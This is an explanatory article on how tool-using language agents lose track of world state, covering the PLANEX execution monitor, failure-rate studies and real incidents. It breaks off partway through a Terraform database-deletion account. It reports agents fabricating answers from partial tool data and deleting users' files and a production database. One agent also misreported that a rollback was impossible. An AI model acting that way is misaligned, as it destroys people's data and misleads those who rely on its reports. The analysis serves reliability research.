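# How tool-using language agents lose track of world state and fail to recover

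## What an agent knows about the world it acts on

A tool-using language agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software. It may search a database, edit files, run commands, change a flight booking or steer a robot arm. Each operation available to the model is called a tool. The model only reads and writes text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into actions. The agent therefore learns about the state of the files or the database only from the text that tools return, which can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. When it is, the agent may keep working for many steps from a picture of the world that is no longer true or never was.

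Roboticists faced this problem long before language models existed. By 1971, the program that executed the robot Shakey's plans checked between actions whether the world matched the state expected at that point in the plan, which roboticists call execution monitoring.

### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move three files, January, February and March, from a folder named "inbox" to one named "archive". The program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and responds with a tool call to list the contents of the inbox. The harness runs the call and appends the result, the three file names, to the prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again and calls a tool to move January. The harness moves the file and appends the tool's reply. This loop continues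 until the model writes a message with no tool call, such as "All three files are in the archive."

Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes much the same cycle for Claude Code. In Anthropic's sample session, the model runs a set of failing tests, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports success within four passes through the loop.

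Codex resends the entire history with every request, so nothing carries over from one step to the next unless the harness includes it again. Because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it passes a set length. From then on, the model works from that condensed version instead of the full text of earlier tool results.

### World state, record and belief

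The *world state* is the actual condition of the things the agent acts on, such as which of the three files is in which folder right now. The *record* is everything the harness shows the model about the task so far: the instructions, the agent's past actions, the tools' replies and its earlier reasoning. A tool's reply to an action is a *receipt*. The agent's *belief* is what it takes the world state to be, a term that implies nothing about an inner life. Sometimes the agent writes its belief down, as in a note that two files have moved and one remains. More often, the belief can only be inferred from the next action. For example, an agent that deletes the inbox folder is acting as though the folder were empty.

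A survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, has notation that makes the separation exact. Running a tool *d* with arguments *u* while the environment is in state *s* has two results:

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

Here *f* is the feedback and *s*′ is the new state. The agent then draws its next action from a policy π(· | *h*, *m*), where *h* is the history of observations, actions and feedback, and *m* is the model's own memory, such as a summary. The function that runs the tool takes the state *s* as an input, but the policy does not. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that agent designs and benchmarks commonly assume *f* describes *s*′ accurately, though nothing in the notation requires it. Planning theory has an exact rule for revising a belief after each action and observation. A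 language agent instead has a growing text log, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues is no substitute.

A *state divergence* is a difference between the agent's belief and the world state that matters for the task. Without the last condition, every belief would count as a divergence, since every belief is inexact somewhere. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) includes the same condition in its definition of a tool error, counting an output as critically wrong only when its distance from the correct output exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which performance on the task drops. If a household robot's object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, a task about the tomato fails, while a mistake about the bread does much less harm. In the folder example, an error about March's location matters for the task, but an error about its size does not.

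### Four ways to lose track

Suppose first that the disk is full, the move of March fails, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. An agent can easily make this mistake because the standard Unix command for moving a file prints nothing when it succeeds, so if the harness drops the error message, a failed move looks the same as a successful one. Agents also overlook errors that they are shown. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is refused permission to run a shell command and then issues further commands that depend on the change the first one would have made.

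A tool can also return false or partial data. If the listing shows only the first two names, the agent will move January and February correctly and report that the inbox is empty. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a medical-records benchmark whose retrieval tool returned only part of a patient's history by default. The agents were often unaware that the history was incomplete and based later steps on the part they had.

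Even if a listing is complete and correct when the agent reads it, a colleague may rename the March entry a minute later, leaving the agent with an outdated belief. *STT-Arena* (2026) reports that acting on this kind of outdated state was a dominant failure in its tests.

Finally, an agent can hold a wrong belief even when its record is correct. In the file-system tasks that Song and colleagues studied, agents lost track of which directory they were working in and ran file operations in the wrong place. A customer-service agent retrieved every case-handling time it needed but miscalculated the average. When the researchers gave the model only the list of times, it calculated the average correctly every time, so they attribute the original mistake to clutter in the rest of the record. An example trace from Wang and colleagues closely resembles the folder job. The agent runs a command that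 writes a list of files into a text file, sees the blank screen that such a command always leaves, and answers that there are zero files.

How an agent can discover that its picture of the world is wrong depends on how the error arose. If it misremembered something or overlooked an error message, rereading the record may reveal the mistake. But the record often doesn't show that a folder listing was truncated, and it never shows that another user or program renamed a file. In both cases the agent has to check the folder again, and after a truncated listing it has to use a different method.

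### Loud and silent failure

A failure is *loud* when the tool reports an error, and *silent* when no error appears and the step looks successful. Sun and colleagues used "silent" this way in 2024 for tools that return wrong output without signaling an error. Whether a fault is loud or silent depends on more than the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, treats silence as a property of the whole chain linking the agent, the wrapper code, the programming interface and the tool. For example, a database may raise a proper error that a wrapper then turns into an empty list.

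In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built 30 tasks on real files, small databases and a local web server, injected nine kinds of fault, and graded four models' 2,100 runs against known answers. They classified each run as correct, as a fabrication (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or as an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result).

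| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one partial-data run, the agent received only half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The 38.3% figure is, if anything, too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. To check that the returned content was responsible, the researchers varied only that content and kept the point of failure fixed. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit denial.

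The four models were Llama-3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones, but the pattern probably does. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall fabrication rate of the four, at 5.5%, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

### Noticing, finding the cause, repairing

*Recovery* means reaching the goal after a divergence, or at least stopping safely and reporting it truthfully. Sun and colleagues divide the work into failure detection, fault assignment and recovery planning. *HPFA* (2026) describes a similar sequence of detection, localization and revision for reasoning errors in general.

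The folder example shows that an agent can notice a problem without being able to diagnose it, and diagnose it without being able to repair it. Say the agent checks the archive at the end and finds only two files. If the disk was full, it needs to free some space and repeat the move. But the listing could also have been truncated, in which case it needs to fetch the rest, or a colleague could have renamed the file, in which case it needs to search for the new name. It could also have miscounted and still need to move the file it forgot. If it has already deleted the inbox, identifying the cause correctly will not restore the March file.

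Agents can notice a fault without repairing it, as Kaynar and colleagues found when they tested permission faults. An agent can hardly mistake a refusal for data, and most runs ended with the agent admitting failure, but only 6.6% reached the right answer. This was partly because the standard set-up stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7% correct to 81.9%, but the smaller Llama model only went from 0% to 4.2%, which suggests that agents needed both the means to repair the fault and the skill to use them. More effort at the repair stage does not guarantee recovery either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), reasoning models replanned more than their non-reasoning counterparts but recovered no more often.

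Finding the cause of an agent's failure is hard even in hindsight. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested language models as judges that had to find the decisive error in runs already known to have failed. A plain judge picked the right step in 2–4% of cases, and a more structured method did so in 28–31%. On a different set of failures, *FALAT* (2026) reached 46.0% on automatically generated runs and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones. An agent in the middle of a task has a harder job than these judges, because nobody has told it that the run will fail.

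An agent can sometimes recover from a failed call without diagnosing the cause. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a timed-out call succeeded on half of all retries, so blind repetition often worked, and 60.0% of the runs with timeouts ended correctly. Repeating a call doesn't help when it fails because a file has moved.

### Two attempts to count state errors

How large a share of agent failures comes from losing track of the world? Two studies have sorted failed runs by cause.

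For *Aegis*, published in August 2025, Song and colleagues collected 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models (GPT 4.1, GPT 4.1 mini and o3), totalling 3,656 turns. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering airline bookings, retail orders, a file system, customer-relationship management and medical records. The researchers split each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, leaving out mistakes that the agent corrected on its own. Their counts for GPT 4.1 add up to 53 failures.

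| Failure mode | Failures |
|---|---|
| State awareness: wrong about its current position in the environment | 3 |
| State-space navigation: does not find all the data it needs | 13 |
| Tool output processing: draws a wrong result from data it has | 14 |
| Domain rule violation | 4 |
| User instruction not followed | 7 |
| Resource exhaustion: runs out of turns or text | 12 |

Three of the 53 failures, about 6%, are labeled as state errors. All three occurred in the file-system tasks, where they made up 23% of failures (29% for GPT 4.1 mini). But failures under other labels can also involve false beliefs about the world. Ten of the navigation failures come from the medical benchmark, where records were truncated, and an agent that works from half a patient's history has a false belief about the patient. The processing failures include the miscalculated averages. State, navigation and processing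 failures together make up 30 of the 53, or 57%. Not all of these involve a false belief, so the true share is somewhere between 6% and 57%.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, from April 2026, covers more runs but classifies failures in less detail. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks step by step in four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms) and collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, namely environment, instruction, planning error, false assumption, catastrophic forgetting, history error accumulation and memory limitation. The environment category is the closest to state divergence, covering surroundings that change while the agent is acting and agents that fail to detect whether anything has changed. It accounts for 11.3% of failures on websites and 17.3% in operating systems. Planning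 errors were the most common failures for both models tested, at 64.9% for the GPT model and 46.5% for Claude, though environment failures reached 32.5% for Claude. The model versions are uncertain because the text names GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, while some captions name GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These numbers depend heavily on how the categories are defined. The paper's example of an environment failure is a refused shell command that the agent takes as done, and its example of history error accumulation is an invalid command that fails silently and that the agent also takes as done. The two events are nearly the same, yet the second label received 0.1% of operating-system failures and none anywhere else. The low count is therefore weak evidence that early mistakes seldom pile up.

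The choice of benchmark matters as much. GPT 4.1 had no state-awareness failures on the airline and retail tasks in *Aegis*, but those tasks have no working directory to lose track of. Five of its six failures on the customer-relationship tasks came from exhausting the researchers' limit of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Labelling only the first failure also hides any that would have followed. When Song and colleagues changed the medical tools to report how many records remained, navigation failures on those tasks fell from ten to zero, but four tasks then failed by running out of resources.

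Labels also depend on who assigns them. Two experts who sorted the same 40 runs for Wang and colleagues agreed at a kappa of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic judge agreed with one human annotator at 0.84, so it may reproduce that person's reading of the categories more closely than a second expert would. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls step-by-step labels costly and often ambiguous. Kaynar and colleagues changed their method because of the same problem. Their two model judges agreed at only 0.58 when sorting 216 runs by type of behaviour, but agreement rose to 0.91 when the judges instead compared each final answer with the known truth.

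## Shakey's plan executor, 1971: testing the plan's conditions before every step

Execution monitoring checks for mismatches between the world and the plan during a run, while there is still time to change course, whereas the failure studies above identify the decisive error after the run. An early system of this kind controlled Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes, and a computer steered it by radio.

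A program named STRIPS wrote the robot's plans, and another named PLANEX carried them out. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains that PLANEX could not simply run through the steps because an action might not do what it was meant to do, sensor data might be wrong, and mechanical inaccuracies introduced further errors.

### How STRIPS describes an action

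Shakey's world model was a list of statements in formal logic, such as "the robot is in room R1" or "door D1 is open". The list typically had about 160 statements and contained everything the robot believed about the world.

STRIPS describes every action by its preconditions, its deletions (statements that stop being true) and its additions (statements that become true). *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes pushing one box up to another roughly as follows.

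| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The box is pushable, the robot is next to it, and the target is an object in the same room |
| Deletions | The old coordinates of the robot and the box, and whatever they were next to |
| Additions | The box is next to the target, and the robot is next to the box |

Without the deletions, the world model would soon have the same box in two places.

STRIPS plans backwards from the goal. Suppose the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2. STRIPS looks for an action whose additions include "the box is in R1" and finds pushing a box through a door. That action requires the robot to be in R2, which becomes a subgoal that the robot can achieve by going through the door. The finished plan is to go through the door and then push the box into R1. At each stage, a theorem prover checks that the preconditions follow from the world model,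 and STRIPS saves the statements that each proof used. The plan therefore includes a reason for every step. For example, the robot goes through the door because it must be in R2 to push the box.

### Kernels

Fikes and colleagues acknowledged that making a whole new plan after every step would eliminate many execution problems, but they judged this too slow. In their tests, STRIPS took 2 to 12 minutes to find plans of four to seven steps from scratch. Instead of replanning after every step, PLANEX uses the saved proofs to work out which facts must hold at each point in the plan for the remaining steps to succeed. Fikes calls each such set of facts a kernel.

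PLANEX computes the kernels backwards. For a plan of *n* steps, the last kernel, *K*ₙ₊₁, contains the facts that STRIPS used to prove that the goal would be true at the end. For each earlier step *i*,

*K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − *A*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ is the set of facts used to prove the preconditions of step *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the set of facts that step *i* adds. In words, the world must already satisfy the step's own preconditions, plus everything the later steps need that this step will not supply.

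In Fikes's example, the robot has to push three boxes together. The robot and boxes B1 and B2 are in room R1, box B3 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. The goal is for B1 to be next to B2 and B2 next to B3. STRIPS produces a six-step plan, which gives seven kernels. The table leaves out facts that never change in the example, such as which boxes are pushable.

| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Step to run |
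|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot, B1 and B2 in R1; B3 in R2; D1 open | Go to B1 |
| 2 | The same, and robot next to B1 | Push B1 to B2 |
| 3 | Robot and B2 in R1; B3 in R2; D1 open; B1 next to B2 | Go to R2 |
| 4 | Robot and B3 in R2; B2 in R1; D1 open; B1 next to B2 | Go to B3 |
| 5 | Robot in R2 and next to B3; B2 in R1; D1 open; B1 next to B2 | Push B3 into R1 |
| 6 | B2 and B3 in R1; robot next to B3; B1 next to B2 | Push B3 to B2 |
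| 7 | B1 next to B2; B2 next to B3 | None, the task is done |

Kernel 6, the kernel before the last push, illustrates the rule. It omits "B2 next to B3" because the push makes that fact true. It keeps "B1 next to B2" because the push does not make that true, and it adds the push's preconditions.

Kernels show exactly when a wrong belief matters for the task. A fourth box, B4, appears in none of them, so an error about its position would not make PLANEX abandon the plan, although the robot might bump into it. An error about door D1 matters only up to kernel 5.

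If a kernel is true in the world and every action has its declared effects, the rest of the plan will reach the goal. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's reports, notes that a kernel reflects the particular proof STRIPS happened to find, and that other proofs may exist. A kernel can therefore be false even when the remaining steps would still reach the goal.

### From the last kernel to the first

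Before every step, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the last kernel holds, the task is complete. Otherwise PLANEX runs the step belonging to the highest-numbered kernel that holds, then tests again from the end. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

Because PLANEX starts from the end of the plan, it skips steps that have become unnecessary. It also repeats a step that failed, because the kernel for the next step is not yet true. Fikes and colleagues add that the rule can correct poor planning. If STRIPS produces a detour in which one step undoes another, PLANEX skips the detour because the robot is already as far along as it would be afterward.

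Each test required a proof, and proofs were slow, so PLANEX arranges the facts in a table, which the 1972 paper calls a triangle table. Each row holds the facts that one step needs, and each column shows which earlier step supplies them. Column zero holds the facts that were true from the start. A fact that step *j* supplies and step *i* needs belongs to every kernel from *j* + 1 to *i*. When one fact is false, PLANEX can rule out all those kernels without testing them separately.

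### Three boxes and three errors

Fikes follows the plan through an "anticipated scenario", which describes what he expected the system to do, not an actual run. The world model starts with three errors. It has B1 in the wrong place, so it does not record that B1 is already next to B2. It also omits box B5 and lists door D1 as open when it is closed.

PLANEX checks the goal first. According to the world model, B1 is not next to B2, which rules out kernels 3 to 7. Kernel 2 fails because the robot is not next to B1. Kernel 1 holds, so PLANEX runs the first step, and the robot heads for B1's recorded location. On the way it bumps into B5. The movement routine backs the robot up, photographs the obstacle, adds it to the world model and returns control to PLANEX.

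The bump has changed none of the facts in the kernels, so PLANEX runs the first step again. This time the robot steers around B5 and reaches the expected spot but touches nothing. The routine takes a picture of the area and corrects B1's recorded position. Fikes assumes that the picture will show where the box really is.

Now the world model has B1 next to B2. Kernel 3 is the highest kernel that holds, so PLANEX skips the push from B1 to B2 and sends the robot towards R2. At the door, the robot discovers that D1 is closed, and the routine corrects the world model again.

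This time no kernel holds. The first five all need D1 open, kernel 6 needs B3 in R1, and kernel 7 needs B3 next to B2. PLANEX calls STRIPS with every kernel as a possible goal, since reaching any of them would let the robot resume the original plan. STRIPS finds a plan that reaches kernel 6 through a third room, R3. The robot goes to R3, then to R2, moves up to B3, pushes it into R3 and then into R1. PLANEX runs these five steps with their own table and then returns to the original plan, where only the final push remains.

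The team did run a similar test on the real robot. Fikes and colleagues report that Shakey was travelling through one room to reach another when it found a box blocking the door ahead. PLANEX was using a generalized plan, with variables in place of the particular rooms and doors, and it found other values that made a kernel true, so it did not need STRIPS this time. The robot then reached its destination through a fourth room. In Nilsson's more detailed description, a camera routine spots the box, names it, and records that it blocks the door. The routine also assumes, "perhaps optimistically" in the original report's words, that the robot can push the box.

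### PLANEX tests the world model, not the world

Every test in the three-box example compares a kernel with the world model. PLANEX itself has no camera or touch sensor, so it detects B5, the missing box and the closed door only because the movement routines write what they find into the world model.

Nilsson reports that Shakey's routines, with few exceptions, deliberately returned neither answers nor error messages to the programs that called them. The designers had found that an error message might have to pass through several layers of software before it reached a routine that had information about both the world and the goal. Each routine therefore updated the world model, which the calling program checked to see whether the conditions for its next action held. The programmers also distinguished the end of a movement from its success, since a forward roll could end because the robot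 had hit something rather than because it had arrived. Many language agents instead use the message a tool returns as the main evidence that an action worked.

A wrong world model usually leads to a wrong action, but according to the project's reports, taking that action often exposes the error. All three errors in Fikes's example show up this way, when the robot hits something it did not expect, fails to hit something it did expect, or reaches a door it cannot pass.

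Errors in the world model can last until the end of the plan if the robot does not detect them. Suppose someone moves B1 away from B2 while the robot is taking its detour through R3. None of the remaining steps involves B1, so the world model will still show the two boxes together unless a bump or a camera view reveals the change. After the final push, PLANEX will correctly test the kernel against this outdated model, find both goal facts there, and return success.

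Shakey had a partial safeguard against its world model becoming outdated. The model included an estimate of the probable error in the robot's position, which grew with every movement. When the estimate exceeded a set tolerance, a routine photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb, recalculated the position and reset the estimate. The model included such estimates for positions and angles, but not for statements such as "B1 is next to B2".

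PLANEX also handled repeated failure poorly. If an action leaves the relevant facts unchanged, the same kernel still holds and PLANEX runs the same step again. Fikes's published algorithm sets no limit on these repeats. The routines below PLANEX stopped an action after three attempts by default, but they didn't measure whether it was making progress. For an action that consistently fails to produce one of its declared effects, Fikes and colleagues suggested correcting the description, narrowing the preconditions or repairing the action routine, but they had no algorithm for doing so.

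### Later monitors

Later systems also checked a plan against the reasons behind it. The monitor in SIPE, a planner from the same institute, used the plan's stored rationale to find problems and possible repairs. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumes that new information reaches the monitor already expressed as logical statements, and does not address how to obtain them from sensors.

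In 1986, Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi described a program that analyzed a plan, inserted requests for perception at suitable points, and predicted what the sensors should report if the plan was working. In 1998, De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski formalized execution monitoring in logic, defining it as a robot's process of observing the world for discrepancies with its internal representation and recovering from them. By that definition, PLANEX does only part of the monitoring, because the routines below it do the observing.

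In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, Borrajo and Veloso (2024) use the stored reasons for a plan's steps to decide where a robot should look. Their planner records these reasons as causal links, each consisting of an action, a fact it produces and a later action that needs the fact. During execution, the robot checks the facts in these links and the expected effects of its latest action. In one example, a robot has to collect two objects from different rooms, but after its first move another agent hands it the second object. The program removes the step of grasping that object, then the step of preparing it, and then the trip to fetch it, because they are no longer needed, which leaves two of the original six steps.

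Current robot systems follow much the same pattern. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) surveys systems in which each skill has a formal description of its effects. The systems that plan a sequence of actions update their state after each action and replan if an observation is unexpected. Their planners usually work from one assumed state of the world. This makes planning faster, but nothing in the method leads the planner to look for information that might prove the assumption wrong.

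### How often can a plan simply continue?

The backward computation of kernels is a simple case of what planning researchers now call logical regression, which finds the most general condition that must hold before an action for a given condition to hold after it. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) extends an approximate form of it to problems with derived facts. For example, in a puzzle where a player pushes boxes through a maze, the positions of the boxes determine which squares the player can reach. No action sets reachability directly, so the regression has to find the box positions that reachability depends on.

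They tested the method in simulation on eight kinds of planning problem. In each run, the simulator changed one variable to a random new value at a random point in the plan. The monitor then checked whether the new state satisfied any of the stored conditions, as PLANEX does with its kernels. If it did, the plan could resume from the point matching that condition, and the run counted as a recovery. The simulator made no new plans. It repeated the test 10,000 times for each problem and each setting of the method.

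| Problem type | Recovery, smallest problem | Recovery, largest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply restoration | 71.6% | 18.9% |
| Elevator scheduling (Miconic) | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| Shifting maze (Labyrinth) | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Optical telegraph | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Quantum circuit layout | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| Dining philosophers | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Stacking blocks | 24.5% | 2.2% |
| Box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

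Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning about half the time. The rates in the table are lower, averaging 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest. These rates come from a setting in which variables with many possible values were more likely to change. This lowered recovery in some domains, including the optical telegraph, so the rates in other settings may be closer to half.

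Much of the variation depends on how many facts are irrelevant to the rest of the plan. In the elevator problems, the stored conditions left 49% of the variables open on average, so a random change often affected a variable that didn't matter. The smallest Sokoban problem has only three variables that actions set directly, with 70 more derived from them. The regression could not leave any of the three open, so almost every change broke the plan.

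The number of open variables does not fully explain the recovery rate. The maze problems left 31% of variables open on average, yet recovery on the largest ones was close to zero. One possible reason is that variables in larger problems can take more values, so a random new value is less likely to match the state at any point in the plan.

These rates also assume that the monitor detects the changed state correctly. They measure how often a plan remains usable after an unexpected change that the system has already noticed. Noticing the change is the harder part, both for Shakey and for a language agent.

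### What the plain agent loop lacks

A language agent chooses its next action afresh after every step, which resembles the approach that Fikes and colleagues dismissed as too inefficient. The execution problems remain, because each new choice draws on the same record, including any errors in it.

The plain loop has no declared effects. The model usually gets a prose description of what each tool does and which arguments it takes. The description seldom lists conditions that the harness could test before and after the call.

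The loop also does not store the reason for each step. A model may explain in its reasoning why it is moving a file, but the harness does not link that move to the later action that depends on it. If the harness condenses the record, the explanation may disappear.

Nothing in the loop tests the state before a step runs. The model can check the state itself, and capable models often do, but the harness runs any permitted call either way.

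Suppose an agent with these parts runs the folder job from the previous section, and its plan is to move January, February and March to the archive and then delete the inbox. The kernel before the deletion requires all three files to be in the archive. If the move of March has failed, a fresh listing of the archive shows that this kernel is false. The kernel before it is true, because it requires March to be in the inbox and the other two files in the archive, so the executor repeats the move. On a full disk the move will keep failing, but the executor will not delete the inbox. If the harness instead treats the move command's lack of output as proof that March has arrived, the kernel will appear to hold and the executor will delete the inbox.

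Someone would have to write the declarations first. Fikes and colleagues needed only ten action descriptions for their experiments. Wertheim and Brafman expect the work to shrink, because many users can share one description and language models are increasingly able to write them. They give more weight to the objection that no formal description captures everything that can happen, and they rely on replanning to cover the gaps. A general command line is especially hard to describe, because the effects of a call depend on the command the model writes.

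## Two deletions of real data: Gemini CLI in 2025 and Claude Code with Terraform in 2026

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at Cyware, gave Gemini CLI a task much like the folder example and lost his files. Seven months later, Claude Code deleted the database of an online course platform. Both agents worked through a general command line, with no declared effects and no kernels to test.

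### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gupta was comparing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, with Claude Code. He asked Gemini CLI to rename its working folder and move the files into a new folder named "anuraag_xyz project".

ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes Gupta's original GitHub post as deleted. Vanlightly read the transcript and gives the clearest account of the session in *Remediation*. Hacker News readers also quoted some of the commands in a discussion that frontpage mirrors. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and presents the whole sequence as an allegation.

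The agent could not rename the folder while working inside it, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files into it. It tried to create the new folder one level up, outside the folder where Gupta had started the agent. It then ran a move command with a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for every file. A wildcard move leaves subfolders behind, and one Hacker News reader thinks this is why the agent then moved the subfolders individually. Finally, it listed the original folder, found no files and reported this stage complete. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work.

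| Action | What the agent believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | The folder exists | The folder apparently did not exist |
| Move everything into it | The files are in the new folder | The files had left the old folder but were not in a new one |
| List the old folder | It is empty, so the move worked | It was empty because the files were gone |
| Move the files back | The new folder holds the files | There was no such folder to move them from |

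The accounts do not establish whether Gemini CLI showed the model an error when the first command failed. The agent either overlooked an error it was shown or had no reason to stop because the failure was silent.

After the move, the agent checked the old folder rather than the destination. The old folder would be empty whether the files had arrived or been lost, so only a listing of the destination could have shown whether the move had worked.

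### How a move can overwrite files

Gupta's explanation for the loss depends on how Windows handles a missing folder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeats this explanation, as does an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*.

The Windows command `move` can move or rename a file. If the target is an existing folder, the file goes into it. Otherwise, the command renames the file, as tldr's *move* explains. Suppose the agent in the folder example moves its three files to "archive" one at a time, but no archive folder exists. The first command renames January to "archive". The second gives February the same name, overwriting January, and the third overwrites February with March. Only March's contents are left, in a file named "archive". Windows reports "1 file(s) moved" each time,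 just as it would if the folder existed.

A backslash at the end of the target name prevents this, because Windows then requires the target to be a folder. When a Hacker News reader tried it with a missing folder, Windows gave a path-not-found error and moved nothing.

Agents have destroyed files by this kind of overwriting in other cases. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user's report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, describes an agent that tried to rename hundreds of images on a Mac. Its script relied on a feature of the bash command shell but ran in a different shell, zsh. The script gave every image the same new name, so each file overwrote the one before it and only one of about 883 remained.

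It is less certain that Gupta lost his files this way. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows tool and that AI had helped with his analysis. Several Hacker News readers found problems with the analysis.

The wildcard is one problem, because the command's built-in help, which CodeProject reproduces, describes renaming only for moves of a single file. According to one reader, a wildcard move to a missing folder stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another reader says that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. These accounts conflict, but the files would survive under either one.

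Another is that Windows normally prompts for confirmation before overwriting anything. Microsoft's documentation lists an exception for commands run from a batch script, and a reader suggested that Gemini CLI might have run its commands that way. Gupta cited the same documentation for the renaming behavior, but the page does not cover what happens when the target folder is missing.

Overwriting should also have left one file with the missing folder's name, but a reader who went through the command output found no such file. This is the most serious objection because it concerns what was on the disk afterward, not how Windows usually behaves.

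One reader guessed instead that Gemini CLI's own restrictions caused the loss. The target was outside the project folder, so the tool may have removed the files from their old location without writing them to the new one. It is also unclear how far tests of `move` apply, because the AI Incident Database describes the log as a PowerShell conversation. In PowerShell, a newer Windows shell, `move` runs a different command, Move-Item.

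The files left the old folder but never reached the place where the agent thought they were. The evidence does not show how they disappeared.

### The confession and the failed recovery

When the agent could not find the files, it wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and blamed its own "gross incompetence". Many news reports repeated these quotes, but the quotes contain no information about the cause.

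In the rest of the message, the model suggests that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that the later moves sent the files to "an unknown location". It was guessing from the same record that had misled it earlier. Its explanation also doesn't match Gupta's theory, because overwritten files no longer exist in any location.

An agent's account of its own failure can be wrong about basic facts. In the same month, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. ITPro reports that the agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which discusses how to reconstruct losses involving AI, concludes from the Replit case that investigators should rely on logs, database state and backups instead of the agent's narrative.

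Gemini's attempt to retrieve the files failed because it relied on the same false assumption as the original move, that the destination folder existed. Gemini then reported that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty.

Vanlightly calls this growing gap between the agent's picture and reality "mental model drift". After reading the transcript, he was not sure he would want such an agent to attempt a repair, since it might do more damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a case where an attempted repair did more damage. Gemini CLI had read only fragments of some large files and wrote the fragments back over the originals, then tried to recover with a git command that made the loss worse.

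Agents sometimes repair this kind of mistake. A Hacker News reader posted part of a session in which Claude meant to remove one unused function but deleted the whole source file. Claude noticed the error and restored the file with an undo command, which the reader pointed out was the wrong command. The undo still worked because Claude had instructions to save a version after every terminal command, so the latest version was only one step old.

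### Read-after-write

Gupta attributed the failure to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, in which the agent follows every command that changes something with one that reads the result. With this check, the agent would have created the folder, listed the parent folder to see whether the new one was there, and only then moved the files.

If the folder was missing, this check would have revealed that before any of Gupta's files moved. But if the folder existed and the move itself destroyed the files, as the theory about Gemini CLI's restrictions allows, the agent would have passed the check and still lost them. To limit the loss, it would have needed another check after moving the first file, but the wildcard command moved all the files at once. An agent that moves one file, finds it at the destination and then moves the rest would lose at most one file under any of the proposed explanations.

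The destination was also outside the folder that the agent's file tools could read. The agent might have been able to list it through the command line, but it could just as easily have been refused. Even a refusal would have been useful before the move, because it would have shown that the agent had no way to confirm that anything arrived.

### Terraform and the wrong state file

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes the next 24 hours.

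The agent was working with Terraform, a program that builds and changes cloud infrastructure from a written configuration. The configuration lists what should exist, such as servers, networks and databases. A separate *state file* lists what Terraform already manages and links each entry to the real resource in the cloud. Three commands matter here:

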